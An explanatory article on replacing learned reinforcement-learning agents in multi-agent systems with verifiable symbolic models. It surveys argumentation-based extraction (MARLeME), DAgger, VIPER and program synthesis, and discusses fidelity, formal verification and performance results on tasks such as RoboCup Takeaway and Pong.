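# Replacing Learned Agents in Multi-Agent Systems with Verifiable Symbolic Models

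## What does it mean to replace a learned agent with a symbolic one?

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act in a shared environment and affect one another. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi et al., 2020) defines an agent as software that decides and acts without human supervision. Many agents now learn their behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and training shifts it towards the actions that brought higher rewards. The result is a learned policy, usually a neural network, that turns the agent's observations into actions. A symbolic agent does the same job with an explicit structure such as a decision tree, a set of rules or a short program. Replacing a learned agent means removing its network and letting a symbolic agent act instead. This is attractive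 because engineers can prove things about the symbolic agent that they often cannot, in practice, prove about the network.

In a simple example, three warehouse robots each drive along their own aisle, and the aisles meet at a single floor cell. Every turn, each robot either moves one cell forward or waits. If two robots enter the crossing at once, they collide, and if all three wait for one another, no shelves get delivered. Real warehouses have this problem on a large scale. *DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025) describes a worldwide fleet of hundreds of thousands of robots, and floors where interactions among hundreds of them cause congestion and deadlocks. The three-robot example is a simplification because each robot decides for itself, whereas in Amazon's warehouses a central coordinator issues the tasks, and the DeepFleet models forecast movement. Learned policies are also used in planning.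 In *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026), a policy trained by reinforcement learning sets the robots' priorities for a path planner, and in simulation it manages bottlenecks before they get worse.

### The Markov game

The usual mathematical description of such a system is the Markov game. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, define it for N agents with these parts:

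- S, the set of states. A state describes the whole situation at one moment: where all three robots stand, where they are heading, what they carry.
- Oᵢ, the observations of agent i. An agent seldom gets the whole state. Suppose each robot gets only its distance to the crossing and whether something stands on it.
- Aᵢ, the actions of agent i: here, move forward or wait.
- P, the transition function, which takes the current state and the actions of all the agents together and returns the next state.
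- rᵢ, the reward of agent i, a number for each turn.
- πᵢ, the policy of agent i, a function from Oᵢ to Aᵢ.

Training is a search for a policy with a high return, which is the discounted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over the coming turns. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten turns away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

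Because P takes all the robots' actions at once, the result of one robot's move depends on what the other two do in the same turn. How well a policy works therefore depends on the other robots' policies, and changing one robot can make the others perform worse even if their policies stay the same.

The reward discourages collisions but doesn't rule them out. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) trained simulated drones to capture targets on a grid, with 10 points for each capture and a 1-point penalty for each collision. The drones did learn to fly cautiously, but under this reward a policy could still accept a collision to capture a target. Anyone who wants a guarantee that the drones never collide, or collide at most once in a hundred flights, has to establish it separately.

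### Safety-critical and security-critical agents

Not every agent needs that. Fisher and colleagues call an action safety-critical only if its failure could kill people or seriously damage property or the environment. An agent is safety-critical if its errors harm us directly, and security-critical if they help others to harm us. This distinction goes back at least to a 1992 paper by Burns, McDermid and Dobson, quoted in *Towards Experimental Assessment of Security Threats*. A robot that hauls heavy shelves through an aisle where people walk is safety-critical. A robot that releases parcels at the loading gate is security-critical, because a wrong release injures nobody but could help a thief. Many agents are both.

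Accidental errors and deliberate attacks call for different guarantees. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates this with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, detects accidental corruption, but an attacker can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. Protecting against the attacker requires a code that depends on a secret key.

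Farooq and Iqbal's proof about drones has the same gap. Among other properties, they checked that the probability of a collision is at most 1% when the drones start from random positions on the grid. They list clustered and adversarial starting positions among the cases that the result does not cover. The figure is useful for safety if the drones do start at random, but it is much less useful for security, because an adversary who can influence the starting positions will pick bad ones, and a bound averaged over random starts may not hold for those. A security-critical agent needs a guarantee that covers every input the adversary can produce. Rushby (1993), in *Critical System Properties*, observed that the safety and security traditions specify and assure their systems by quite different means, and called the relationship between the two properties "much debated".

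### What a symbolic agent looks like

The commonest kind is the decision tree. It puts one test after another to the observation, each test comparing a single feature with a cutoff, until it reaches a leaf, and the leaf holds an action. For one of the robots on its way to the crossing, a tree might read:

```
if the crossing is more than one cell ahead: move forward
else if something stands on the crossing: wait
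else: move forward
```

A rule set lists conditions with their actions, without the fixed order of tests. In a fuzzy rule set, a condition such as "the crossing is near" can be true to a degree. An argumentation framework adds a way to settle conflicts between rules. Each rule is an argument for some action, conflicting arguments attack each other, and a ranking decides which one prevails. For example, "robot A should enter" conflicts with "robot B should enter", and if the first ranks higher, B waits. A program can also do arithmetic and keep a memory, so a robot could count the turns it has waited and claim the crossing after ten.

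Suppose we want to verify that a robot following the three-line tree never drives onto a crossing that it observes to be occupied. The tree has three paths. On the first, the robot moves one cell, but the crossing is at least two cells away. On the second, it waits. On the third, it enters the crossing, but only after finding no obstacle. These three checks cover every observation the robot could have. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses trees because they are "highly structured" and so easy to verify, yet can still represent complex policies if they are large enough. Farooq and Iqbal's trees have about 1,800 internal nodes for each drone. A machine can easily check a tree of that size, but it is too long for a person to read through.

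A neural network has no such list of paths. In the most common design, each unit passes its input on if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, and each combination of active and inactive units gives the network a different formula. A hundred units allow as many as 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, roughly a 1 followed by thirty zeros. Some methods skip most of them, but *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) notes that the general verification problem is NP-hard and that worst-case computation grows exponentially with the size of the network. On one benchmark in the survey, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map every input that led to an unsafe output, while an approximate method covered about 90% of that region in a third of a second, with a small error.

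The claim that networks "cannot be checked" is too strong, because existing tools can verify a network's choice in a single situation. For example, they can prove that it never picks "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead and sensor noise stays within a set bound. Marzari and colleagues consider this step-wise checking the most mature part of the field. Proving that a long series of decisions never ends in a collision is much harder, and they count multi-agent systems among the open challenges. The tree is still easier to check, by a large margin unless the network is very small.

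### Explaining, replacing, guarding

Engineers usually obtain a symbolic agent by extraction, in which they record what a learned policy, called the expert, does in many states and fit a decision tree or a program to the records. They then use this copy in different ways, which affects how useful a proof about it is.

The symbolic copy can be used to explain the learned expert, which stays in service. A mistake in the tree then misleads whoever reads it but doesn't affect what the robots do. Farooq and Iqbal took this approach when they verified trees as stand-ins for the drones' networks. They state that their proof is about an abstraction and supports conclusions about the networks only through the measured similarity between the two.

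They can also replace the expert with the copy, as *MARLeME* (Kazhdan, Shams and Liò, 2020) proposed for agents "that are particularly safety and security critical". The robot then makes whatever mistakes the tree makes, but a proof about the tree is also a proof about the robot's controller, so nobody has to show that the tree resembles the expert.

Another option is to let the learned agent keep choosing actions but add a shield, a verified component that monitors the agent and overrides any action that would violate the required property.

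Replacement can be partial, where one or more agents become symbolic and the others keep their networks, or full, where the whole team becomes symbolic. At the crossing, partial replacement might give robot B the three-line tree and leave A and C unchanged. But A and C learned to drive alongside B's old network, and may depend on behaviour that the tree does not reproduce. Milani and colleagues built an extraction method for each situation. The first fits each agent's tree while the experts still run all the other agents, treating those experts as part of the environment. The second grows the whole team's trees together, because trees fitted separately do not reliably capture coordination. Full replacement makes every agent open to proof, but it also discards everything the team had learned at once.

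### Fidelity, specification and proof

Fidelity, the standard measure of how well a copy matches its expert, is the share of states in which both choose the same action. Farooq and Iqbal measured it on 20,000 recorded decisions not used in the fitting and got 97.9% for teams of five. That is high, but a drone's tree and its network would still differ about four times in a full 200-turn episode of their task.

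Fidelity also gives every state equal weight. Suppose a robot makes one decision at a crossing for every forty-nine in open aisles. A tree that matches the network in the aisles but disagrees with it at every crossing has a fidelity of 98%. Fidelity is therefore a fair summary of how closely the tree resembles the network, but it is a poor guide to safety unless one also knows where the two disagree.

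Proving safety requires a specification, which states the required property in an unambiguous formal language. Farooq and Iqbal write their collision limit as P≤0.01[◇ collision], which means that the probability of a collision at some point in the episode (◇) must be at most 0.01. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually produced by machine, that a model meets the specification in every case the model allows.

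Testing is the alternative, and it works well for many purposes, but it can't guarantee how the system will behave in runs that weren't tested. Fisher and colleagues note that certification from logs of real executions covers only the observed runs. Statistics can reduce this uncertainty but not eliminate it. If a robot passes the crossing a thousand times without a collision, and those passages are a fair sample of normal use, the true collision rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. At ten thousand passages a day, that rate would mean about thirty collisions a day. This bound doesn't hold against an adversary, because the sample covers only normal use.

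Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree for a simplified game of Pong, in which a paddle has to keep a bouncing ball in play. The tree earned a perfect score when it played, but their verifier found a starting position from which it loses. They discovered this fault only by attempting a proof, and could then remove it by making the paddle slightly longer.

The three-line tree shows one limit of a proof. If two robots both run the tree and each is one cell away from the same empty crossing, both will find it free, enter and collide, although neither has violated the property proved above.

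Whether the replacement is worthwhile therefore depends on what engineers can prove about the symbolic agent and the system around it, and on what is lost with the old network. That network had a record of test runs, partners that had adapted to it, and perhaps some resistance to opponents it had met in training. The tree that replaces it chooses the same action in most states, but it is a different agent, so engineers have to establish each of these again.

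## What did the first proposal to replace agents do, and what did it show?

Kazhdan and colleagues proposed replacing the critical members of a learned team with symbolic models in the paper that introduced MARLeME, a software library for building those models. They gave a talk on the paper at a workshop on symbolic knowledge and machine learning in December 2019 (KR2ML, *Schedule*, 2019) and published it at a conference in 2020. Other researchers had already extracted symbolic models from single agents, but Kazhdan and colleagues knew of no earlier open-source library for doing this with whole teams.

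MARLeME needs only logs of the agents' states and actions, so it works with any training method. The library can hold several kinds of symbolic model, including decision trees and fuzzy rules. The experiments used argumentation because agents in a team often have incomplete knowledge and conflicting aims, and argumentation can handle both.

### Arguments, attacks and values

An abstract argumentation framework, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, is a pair (Arg, Att). Arg is a set of arguments, and Att lists which arguments attack which. What the arguments are about plays no part in the theory. The problem is to find the arguments that a reasoner can accept together, and a few definitions settle it:

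- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member.
- A set defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- An admissible set is complete if it also contains every argument that it defends.
- The grounded extension is the smallest complete set. Every framework has exactly one, though it may be empty.

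One finds the grounded extension by accepting every argument that has no attacker and removing every argument that those attack. This may leave other arguments with no attackers, so one accepts them too and repeats the process until nothing changes.

This procedure is sceptical, and it cannot resolve an even conflict. *Argumentation Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Gao and Toni, 2014) gives the example of one argument for having dinner at home and another for going to a restaurant. Each attacks the other, so neither is acceptable and the grounded extension is empty. Value-based argumentation, which Trevor Bench-Capon added later, breaks the tie by attaching a value to each argument and ranking the values. An attack then succeeds unless its target has the higher-ranked value. If dinner at home is cheap, the restaurant saves time, and cheapness ranks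 above saving time, the argument for home is accepted.

In MARLeME, the values are integers in a lookup table. Every argument has the form "if this condition holds, this agent should take this action". Two arguments attack each other if they recommend different actions to the same agent, or the same action to different agents. The second case helps teamwork by stopping two agents from doing the same job.

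### One decision in Takeaway

The main test was RoboCup Takeaway, a simulated football game. A team of keepers follows a fixed, hand-written strategy to keep the ball, while a team of learning takers, with one fewer player, tries to win it. An episode ends when a taker gets the ball or the ball leaves the field, so the takers aim for short episodes. K1 is the keeper with the ball, K2 is the keeper nearest to K1, and so on. A taker can tackle the ball or mark one of the other keepers, which means blocking the path of a pass to that keeper.

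Gao and Toni had written five kinds of argument for this game, and Kazhdan and colleagues reused them:

- Tackle the ball if you are the taker closest to it.
- Mark a keeper who is open, with no taker near the line of the pass.
- Mark a keeper who is far from all the takers.
- Mark a keeper if, seen from the ball, the angle between you and that keeper is the smallest of any taker's.
- Mark a keeper if you are the taker closest to that keeper.

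With three takers and four keepers, this makes 39 arguments. Gao and Toni work through a smaller game with two takers and three keepers. Taker 1 is closest to the ball and to K2, and has the smallest angle to both K2 and K3. Taker 2 is closest to K3. Five arguments therefore apply. Taker 1 has one argument for tackling, two for marking K2 (angle and distance) and one for marking K3 (angle), while taker 2 has one for marking K3 (distance). They rank the tackling argument highest, and rank the angle and distance arguments equally below it.

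Taker 1's argument for tackling conflicts with its three arguments for marking, but it ranks above them, so their attacks on it fail. This leaves it with no attackers, so taker 1 accepts it and rejects the three marking arguments. One of those, "taker 1 should mark K3", was the only argument that attacked "taker 2 should mark K3", so the latter is now acceptable too. Taker 1 goes for the ball and taker 2 marks K3.

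The outcome depends heavily on the ranking. If tackling ranked below angle and distance in the same situation, every argument would have a successful attacker, and neither taker would get an action. MARLeME avoids such deadlocks between equally ranked arguments by giving each argument a different rank. But a teammate's arguments can still defeat all of a taker's arguments, so the designer must also choose a default action. Gao and Toni's hand-coded takers tackle the ball when they have no recommended action.

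Gao and Toni also proved that the accepted arguments recommend at most one action to each agent, and each action to at most one agent. If "enter the crossing" were one of these actions, at most one warehouse robot would be advised to enter, which the three-line tree could not ensure. But the proof requires every agent to know which arguments apply to its teammates, and all the agents to rank the arguments in the same order. If robot A's table puts A first and robot B's table puts B first, both drive in. MARLeME's algorithm does not enforce a common order if engineers run it on each agent's logs separately.

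### How the algorithm finds the ranking

People supply the arguments and the attack rule, and the algorithm works out the ranking from the logs. For each recorded decision, it separates the arguments that applied into those that recommended the action the expert took and those that recommended something else. It then pairs each argument in the first group with each in the second, and adds 1 to the weight of the arrow from the first argument to the second. In the resulting preference graph, a heavy arrow from X to Y means that the expert often followed X rather than Y when both applied.

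The algorithm then ranks the arguments so that every arrow points from a higher-ranked argument to a lower-ranked one. This is impossible if the arrows form a loop, so the algorithm first deletes every arrow whose count is below a threshold the user sets. If the remaining arrows don't determine the order of two arguments, the algorithm uses a default ranking that the user also provides.

Take three arguments for one taker, with invented counts from 77 decisions in which exactly two of the three applied:

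| The two arguments that applied | Expert followed the first | Expert followed the second |
|---|---|---|
| Tackle, mark K2 | 40 | 5 |
| Mark K2, mark K3 | 12 | 8 |
| Mark K3, tackle | 9 | 3 |

The expert mostly preferred tackling to marking K2, marking K2 to marking K3, and marking K3 to tackling, which forms a loop. The lowest whole-number threshold that breaks every loop is 10. It leaves two arrows, of weights 40 and 12, which rank tackling first, marking K2 second and marking K3 third. A symbolic taker with this ranking agrees with the expert in 55 of the 77 decisions, or 71%. It always tackles when choosing between tackling and marking K3, although the expert marked K3 in nine of those twelve decisions.

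The order mark K3, tackle, mark K2 would agree with the expert in 57 decisions, so the algorithm does not always find the best order. No order agrees in more than 57, because a fixed ranking cannot reproduce an expert's choices when they depend on something the conditions leave out.

For a safety-critical agent, the threshold is more worrying than the small loss in this example suggests. An arrow's weight is a raw count, so it reflects how often a situation came up as well as how consistently the expert behaved in it. Suppose the expert is a warehouse robot that meets a person in its aisle five times in ten thousand decisions and stops every time. The arrow from "stop" to "drive on" has a weight of 5, so a threshold of 10 deletes it. Whether the replacement stops for people then depends on the default ranking rather than on what the expert did.

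### How well the replacements played

Kazhdan and colleagues trained three takers to play against four keepers. These experts used tile coding rather than neural networks. Tile coding is an older technique that divides the state space into overlapping tiles and adds up a learned number for each tile that contains the current state. The team then replaced all three takers with argumentation agents and averaged the results over 1,000 episodes. Episodes lasted 10.71 s with the replacements and 9.55 s with the experts, a performance ratio (the score after replacement divided by the score with the experts) of 1.12. Lower is better in this game, so the replacements did worse. If the reported spreads of 3.8 s and 3.3 s are standard deviations across episodes, the gap is about seven standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance.

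Fidelity was 0.86, 0.68 and 0.84 for the three takers. If these figures refer to the same states, all three replacements matched their experts simultaneously in between 38% and 68% of them. The team would then have departed from the original in at least 32% of states, yet it needed only 12% more time, so many of the departures must have added little time.

Otero, Craandijk and Bex repeated the experiment in *ORLA* (2023) and got worse results. They trained new takers of the same kind to serve as experts, extracted replacements with MARLeME, and had each team play 1,000 matches on fields of three sizes. The experts had trained only on the middle size. They also tested the same 39 arguments with Gao and Toni's hand-made ranking and with a ranking from their own method, ORLA, which uses reinforcement learning to try out rankings in actual matches and has no expert to imitate.

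| Takers (seconds per match, lower is better) | 30 × 30 | 40 × 40 | 60 × 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned experts | 7.28 | 9.14 | 14.99 |
| Arguments with MARLeME's ranking | 8.02 | 12.16 | 19.96 |
| Arguments with the hand-made ranking | 7.06 | 9.68 | 13.27 |
| Arguments with ORLA's ranking | 7.13 | 9.23 | 13.71 |

On the training field, the replacements took 33% longer than the experts, compared with 12% longer in the original experiment. Their fidelities were 0.99, 0.41 and 0.97. These average 0.79, the same as Kazhdan and colleagues' three, so average fidelity is a poor predictor of how a team will play. The taker with 0.41 fidelity was also the only one whose extracted ranking put tackling first. The copying may have failed on the player that mattered most for winning the ball, though Otero and colleagues did not test this.

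The hand-made ranking counts most against extraction, because it used the same arguments and no training data, yet beat the extracted ranking on every field. ORLA's ranking nearly matched the experts on the training field and beat them on the large one. So 39 simple arguments are enough to play Takeaway well, and most of the loss came from imitating an expert through its logs. Otero and colleagues attribute this loss to the logs, which cover only situations the expert reached. They were promoting a rival method, but the hand-made ranking was not theirs. When people understand a task well enough to write down the arguments, an engineer who wants a checkable agent may do better without the expert.

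The preprint of MARLeME has a second experiment, Mountain Car, in which a single car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get up a hill. The expert was a neural network. Kazhdan and colleagues divided position and velocity into 20 intervals each and wrote one argument for each combination of intervals and each of three actions, 1,200 in all. In any state three of these arguments apply, one per action, so the model amounts to a table with 400 cells, and attacks and defence between arguments add little. The model's fidelity was 0.93.

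They also report that episodes ran 18 times faster, taking 2.96 milliseconds instead of 55.3, which they attribute to the symbolic model calculating each action more quickly. These figures measure wall-clock time, so they don't show that the car reached the top in fewer moves. Mountain Car also has only one agent, so the experiment doesn't test the method on teams. For the conference version, Kazhdan and colleagues kept Takeaway but replaced Mountain Car with Cooperative Navigation, in which several agents spread out to cover a set of landmarks.

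### Inspection without proof

Kazhdan and colleagues inspected the extracted models by hand, comparing the five highest-ranked arguments of each taker. Tackling ranked first for all three. After that, taker 1 favoured marking K2 and K3, taker 2 favoured marking K3, and taker 3 favoured marking K4. They interpreted this as a division of roles, but that interpretation is shaky for taker 2, whose model disagreed with the expert in about one decision out of three. They also suggested extracting models repeatedly during training to watch how policies change. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) has a similar aim for single agents and teams, and belongs to a line of work that describes policies in logical rules.

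The preprint recommends automated verification for models too large to read, but it contains no formal proofs. At least one kind of property would have been easy to prove. An argumentation agent acts only on an accepted argument, so the arguments limit what it can do, however the algorithm ranks them. If every argument for releasing a parcel at the loading gate requires that the robot has checked the recipient's identity, the robot never releases a parcel without that check, provided its default action is harmless. Proving this takes one pass through the list of arguments, and the proof holds even if fidelity is low or the threshold is badly chosen.

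The experiments also don't test partial replacement. The abstract describes replacing "all/some" of the agents, but the Takeaway experiment replaced all three takers at once, so the result doesn't show how a symbolic taker would perform alongside learned ones. Given the fidelity figures, an obvious trial would be to replace takers 1 and 3 and keep the learned taker 2.

The dependence on people is harder to remove. Kazhdan and colleagues suggest using a larger set of arguments to improve taker 2's low fidelity, but someone has to write them. Brute-force generation, used in Mountain Car, works for two variables, but ten variables with 20 intervals each would give about ten trillion cells. Milani and colleagues later extracted decision trees for teams instead, using an algorithm that chooses its own tests from the data.

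## How is a decision tree or program extracted from a learned policy?

The simplest extraction method, behaviour cloning, fits the copy to records of the expert's own runs, as MARLeME does with its logs. These records cover only the states the expert reaches. After one mistake, the copy may enter a state the expert never reached, where it has no examples to follow and is likely to make another mistake.

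Suppose the expert robot always waits two cells short of an occupied crossing, so the training records include no example of a robot right beside one. If the copy rolls one cell too far, it ends up in that position, and its action there depends on how its tree happened to fit examples from other positions.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse a copy can perform than the expert it imitates. If a task lasts T steps, each step has a loss between 0 and 1, and the copy disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the states the expert visits, the copy's total loss can exceed the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can affect every step after it. With 200 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, mistakes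 with no lasting effect would add about 0.2 to the total loss, but the bound allows 40. In some tasks the extra loss does grow with the square of T.

More demonstrations of the same kind don't help. Ross and colleagues trained a controller to steer a kart in a racing game by imitating a human driver, and the kart fell off the track as often after training on many laps as after training on a few. The human's laps were all alike, and hardly any showed how to recover from an error. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a controller trained by imitation often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from further away.

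### DAgger

Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), lets the copy choose the states and the expert supply the actions:

1. Run the expert, record its states and actions, and fit a first copy.
2. Run the copy and record the states it visits.
3. Compute what the expert would do in each of those states, and add these pairs to the data.
4. Fit a new copy to all the data so far, and go back to step 2.

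After a set number of rounds, the engineer keeps the copy that did best in validation. The kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

Unlike MARLeME, DAgger requires that engineers can query the expert in any state and run a bad copy without causing harm, usually in a simulator. In a team, the states a copy visits also depend on its teammates, so the relabelled data suit the teammates present during the runs. An adversary may still force the copy into states that no DAgger round reached.

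DAgger also has a better guarantee. Its extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is now an error rate on the states the copies visited, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. But if a single wrong action ruins the rest of the episode, as a collision might, u can be as large as T, and the bound then grows with T² again. Safety-critical agents are likely to face states where this can happen.

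### VIPER and its weight

Bastani and colleagues designed their extraction algorithm, VIPER, with those states in mind. DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. VIPER also uses the expert's Q-function, Q(s,a), which is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s if the expert makes every later decision. V(s) is the same quantity when the expert chooses the present action as well. Each state gets the weight

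w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s,a),

which is the loss from taking the worst available action there. The weight is close to zero where every action leads to much the same result, and large where one of them would be a disaster.

VIPER adds one step to DAgger. Before fitting each tree, it resamples the data, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight, so a high-weight state may appear many times and a harmless one hardly at all. CART, a standard tree-fitting algorithm, then splits this sample in two using the single test that best separates the actions, and repeats the process on each part. For the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of ten games each. If the expert provides only a probability for each action, VIPER uses the logarithm of that probability in place of Q.

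Here is an example with invented values for a warehouse robot:

| State | Q(forward) | Q(wait) | Expert's action | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open aisle | 10 | 9.5 | Forward | 0.5 |
| Occupied crossing | −41 | 9 | Wait | 50 |

With the earlier mix of 49 aisle decisions for every crossing decision, the crossing makes up 2% of the data before resampling and 50 / (50 + 49 × 0.5), or 67%, afterwards. Resampling therefore raises the error of a tree that is right in every aisle and wrong at every crossing from 2% to 67%. If the tree may contain only a few tests, CART is now much more likely to use one on the crossing.

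Bastani and colleagues use a small example to show that simply counting how often a policy agrees with the expert can be very misleading. In one version, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor of 199 cells. The right end gives a reward of 299.5 and the left end gives none, but a side exit one cell before the left end leads down to a reward of 300. The expert walks left and takes the exit. A policy that always goes left agrees with the expert on 99 of 100 moves but misses the exit and gets no reward, while one that always goes right agrees on only one move and gets 299.5.

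Measuring each mistake by how much reward it loses ranks these two policies correctly. VIPER's weight only approximates that loss, because it uses the worst possible action instead of the one the copy took. This keeps the method simple, since each state needs just one number, but it can overstate the loss. In the corridor, any action not allowed in a cell ends the episode without reward. The worst action in nearly every cell therefore loses the full reward of 300, so nearly every cell gets the same weight. By these definitions, the resampling would not favour the better policy in the paper's example.

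The weight also depends on the reward used to train the expert. Farooq and Iqbal's reward counted a capture ten times as heavily as a collision, so VIPER could weight a state where a mistake loses a capture ten times as heavily as one where a mistake causes a collision. An engineer who cares more about collisions would have to change the weights.

### The performance bound

For the weighted method, Bastani and colleagues prove that

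J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + T·ε + Õ(1).

The symbols have these meanings:

- J is a policy's expected cost over an episode, which is its expected total reward with the sign reversed.
- T is the number of steps in an episode.
- ε is the training loss. It is the lowest average loss per step that any single policy of the permitted kind could have had on the states visited in all the rounds, where each disagreement counts according to its state's weight.
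- Õ(1) is a remainder that does not grow with T, apart from logarithmic factors.

With T = 200 and ε = 0.01, the copy would lose at most 2 points of reward plus the remainder. The bound no longer contains DAgger's factor u, but ε now includes the effect of critical mistakes, so it stays small only if some permitted policy does well in the critical states. The bound holds with high probability after a number of rounds that grows with T².

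The proof does not apply to the trees that VIPER produces, because it relies on results from online learning that require a convex loss. A convex loss is shaped roughly like a bowl, so small improvements always lead towards the bottom. The loss for a tree is not convex, since moving a cutoff slightly usually changes nothing and then suddenly changes the action for a whole group of states, and switching to a different feature also changes the tree abruptly. Bastani and colleagues say that no online algorithm with the necessary guarantee exists for trees, so they use a heuristic, refitting a tree to all the data with CART in every round. CART chooses one test at a time and never revises earlier choices, so it can miss a better tree of the same size.

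The bound therefore suggests that the weighting helps, but it guarantees nothing about a particular tree. Engineers have to run the finished tree to measure its score and analyse it to prove that it is safe.

### How large the trees are

In Atari Pong, where a perfect score is 21, Bastani and colleagues compared the smallest trees that reached a given score:

| Score in Pong | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
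| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

The last point made VIPER's tree six times larger. For half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, or 96% of the network's 4,189. A tree with three nodes, consisting of one test and two actions, was enough to balance a pole on a cart.

VIPER's advantage over DAgger has not held up everywhere. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found that weighted and unweighted trees of the same size played Pong about equally well. They suggest that their expert's Q-values may have been poor, or that their different trees and size limits may explain the result. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning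 by Distilling Policies into Programs*, fitting about 40,000 copies of neural experts. DAgger clearly beat behaviour cloning on simple control tasks and simulated robots. The weighted version did best on Atari games, but only about 400 of the copies were for Atari. These results support relabelling much more strongly than weighting.

A tree's performance also depends on the kind of test it uses. An ordinary tree compares one feature with a cutoff, so it needs many tests to express "the ball is above the paddle". The 2024 trees could also test the difference between two features. With 64 nodes, they matched or beat their experts on six of eight Atari games, while trees without such tests fell far short of the experts even when they were large. They also matched the expert on half-cheetah, but failed on two other simulated robots, Walker2d and Hopper. The new tests are easy for a verifier to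 handle because each path through the tree is still a list of linear inequalities.

### Readable or only checkable

At 50 lines a page, the half-cheetah tree would fill about 195 pages, too many for anyone to learn how the runner moves by reading them. But if the tree is well balanced, a person could retrace any single decision in about 13 tests. Kohler and colleagues' 2025 study takes this distinction between following one decision and reading the whole policy from Zachary Lipton, who argues that a compact neural network can be easier to read as a whole than a very deep tree. The study rewrites every policy as plain step-by-step code, then uses the time a policy takes to compute an action to measure how easy one decision is to follow, and its size in bytes to measure how easy the whole policy is to read.

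There is no agreed number of nodes above which a tree stops being interpretable. A person can understand the three-node pole balancer at a glance and could study a 31-node tree in an afternoon. Kohler and colleagues say in their 2024 paper that VIPER's trees have too many rules to be interpretable, which seems right for a tree with 769 nodes and is certainly right for one with 9,757.

A machine can check much larger trees than a person can. Bastani and colleagues computed how far an observation in Pong can shift before the tree's action changes. This took under 3 seconds on the 769-node tree and 36 to 40 seconds on the 7,967-node tree, so the time grew only slightly faster than the size. Proofs about many steps in a row are harder because the calculation must include the tree again at every step.

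A tree that is too long to read can still be safe if the specification is complete. Readability helps engineers find and repair faults that nobody thought to specify. Bhupatiraju, Agrawal and Singh (2018), in *Towards Mixed Optimization for Reinforcement Learning with Program Synthesis*, started with a deliberately bad pole-balancing tree that scored 9.28 on average. They changed it by hand so that the cart moved in the direction the pole was leaning, and the score rose to 104. A second repair raised it to the maximum of 200. This was a toy problem with an obvious fault, but an engineer could not make the same edit to a network's weights.

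Such repairs don't require the whole tree to be readable. When the verifier found a losing position for their 31-node tree, Bastani and colleagues examined that case, saw that the tree chose a clearly poor action in the surrounding region, and added a test at the top to override it. The same approach could work on a much larger tree, because the counterexample shows which path to read.

The inputs have to be meaningful too. Trees for Atari games usually receive the positions of objects instead of pixels. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) tested the effect of having a neural network find those objects. In Boxing, one expert scored 93.0 with exact positions, and the rule set extracted from it scored 91.2. With the learned object finder, a rule set of the same design scored 51.8. In Pong, extraction accounted for more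 of the loss. One expert fell from 19.0 to 15.0 when rules replaced it, and another, whose inputs included many more relations between objects, fell from 17.4 to 4.8. Each figure averages only five episodes. The Boxing result matters for verifying robots that rely on cameras, because a proof about a robot's rules doesn't cover the network that supplies their inputs.

### Extracting programs

A program is harder to find than a tree. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) narrows the search with a sketch, a human-written grammar that fixes the program's general form. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allowed if-then-else choices between PID controllers, a standard industrial type that responds to the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change in error. The search had to find the conditions and all the numerical values.

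Their algorithm first trains a neural expert and collects a pool of programs that behave much like it. It starts from the program that drives best. In each round, it drives with the current program and adds the expert's action for every situation the program met to its data, as DAgger does. It then generates programs with a similar structure, favoring shorter ones, tunes their numerical parameters, and keeps the one that behaves most like the expert. It stops when the reward no longer improves.

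One resulting program sets the accelerator using two of the car's 29 sensors. If the car is almost exactly on the centre line, the program aims for an engine-speed reading of 0.44, and otherwise for 0.40. A driver could understand and question that rule. The lap times show its price, and how much the search depended on each ingredient:

| Driver | Easier track | Harder track |
|---|---|---|
| Neural expert | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
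| Extracted program | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program found without an expert | 2:07.09 | None in 12 hours |
| Program found without relabelling | None in 12 hours | None in 12 hours |
| Program found without a sketch | None in 12 hours | None in 12 hours |

The extracted program was 13% slower than the expert on the easier track and 45% slower on the harder one. But it finished all four tracks not used in training, while the network crashed on each. Verma and colleagues took this as a sign that programs transfer better to new conditions.

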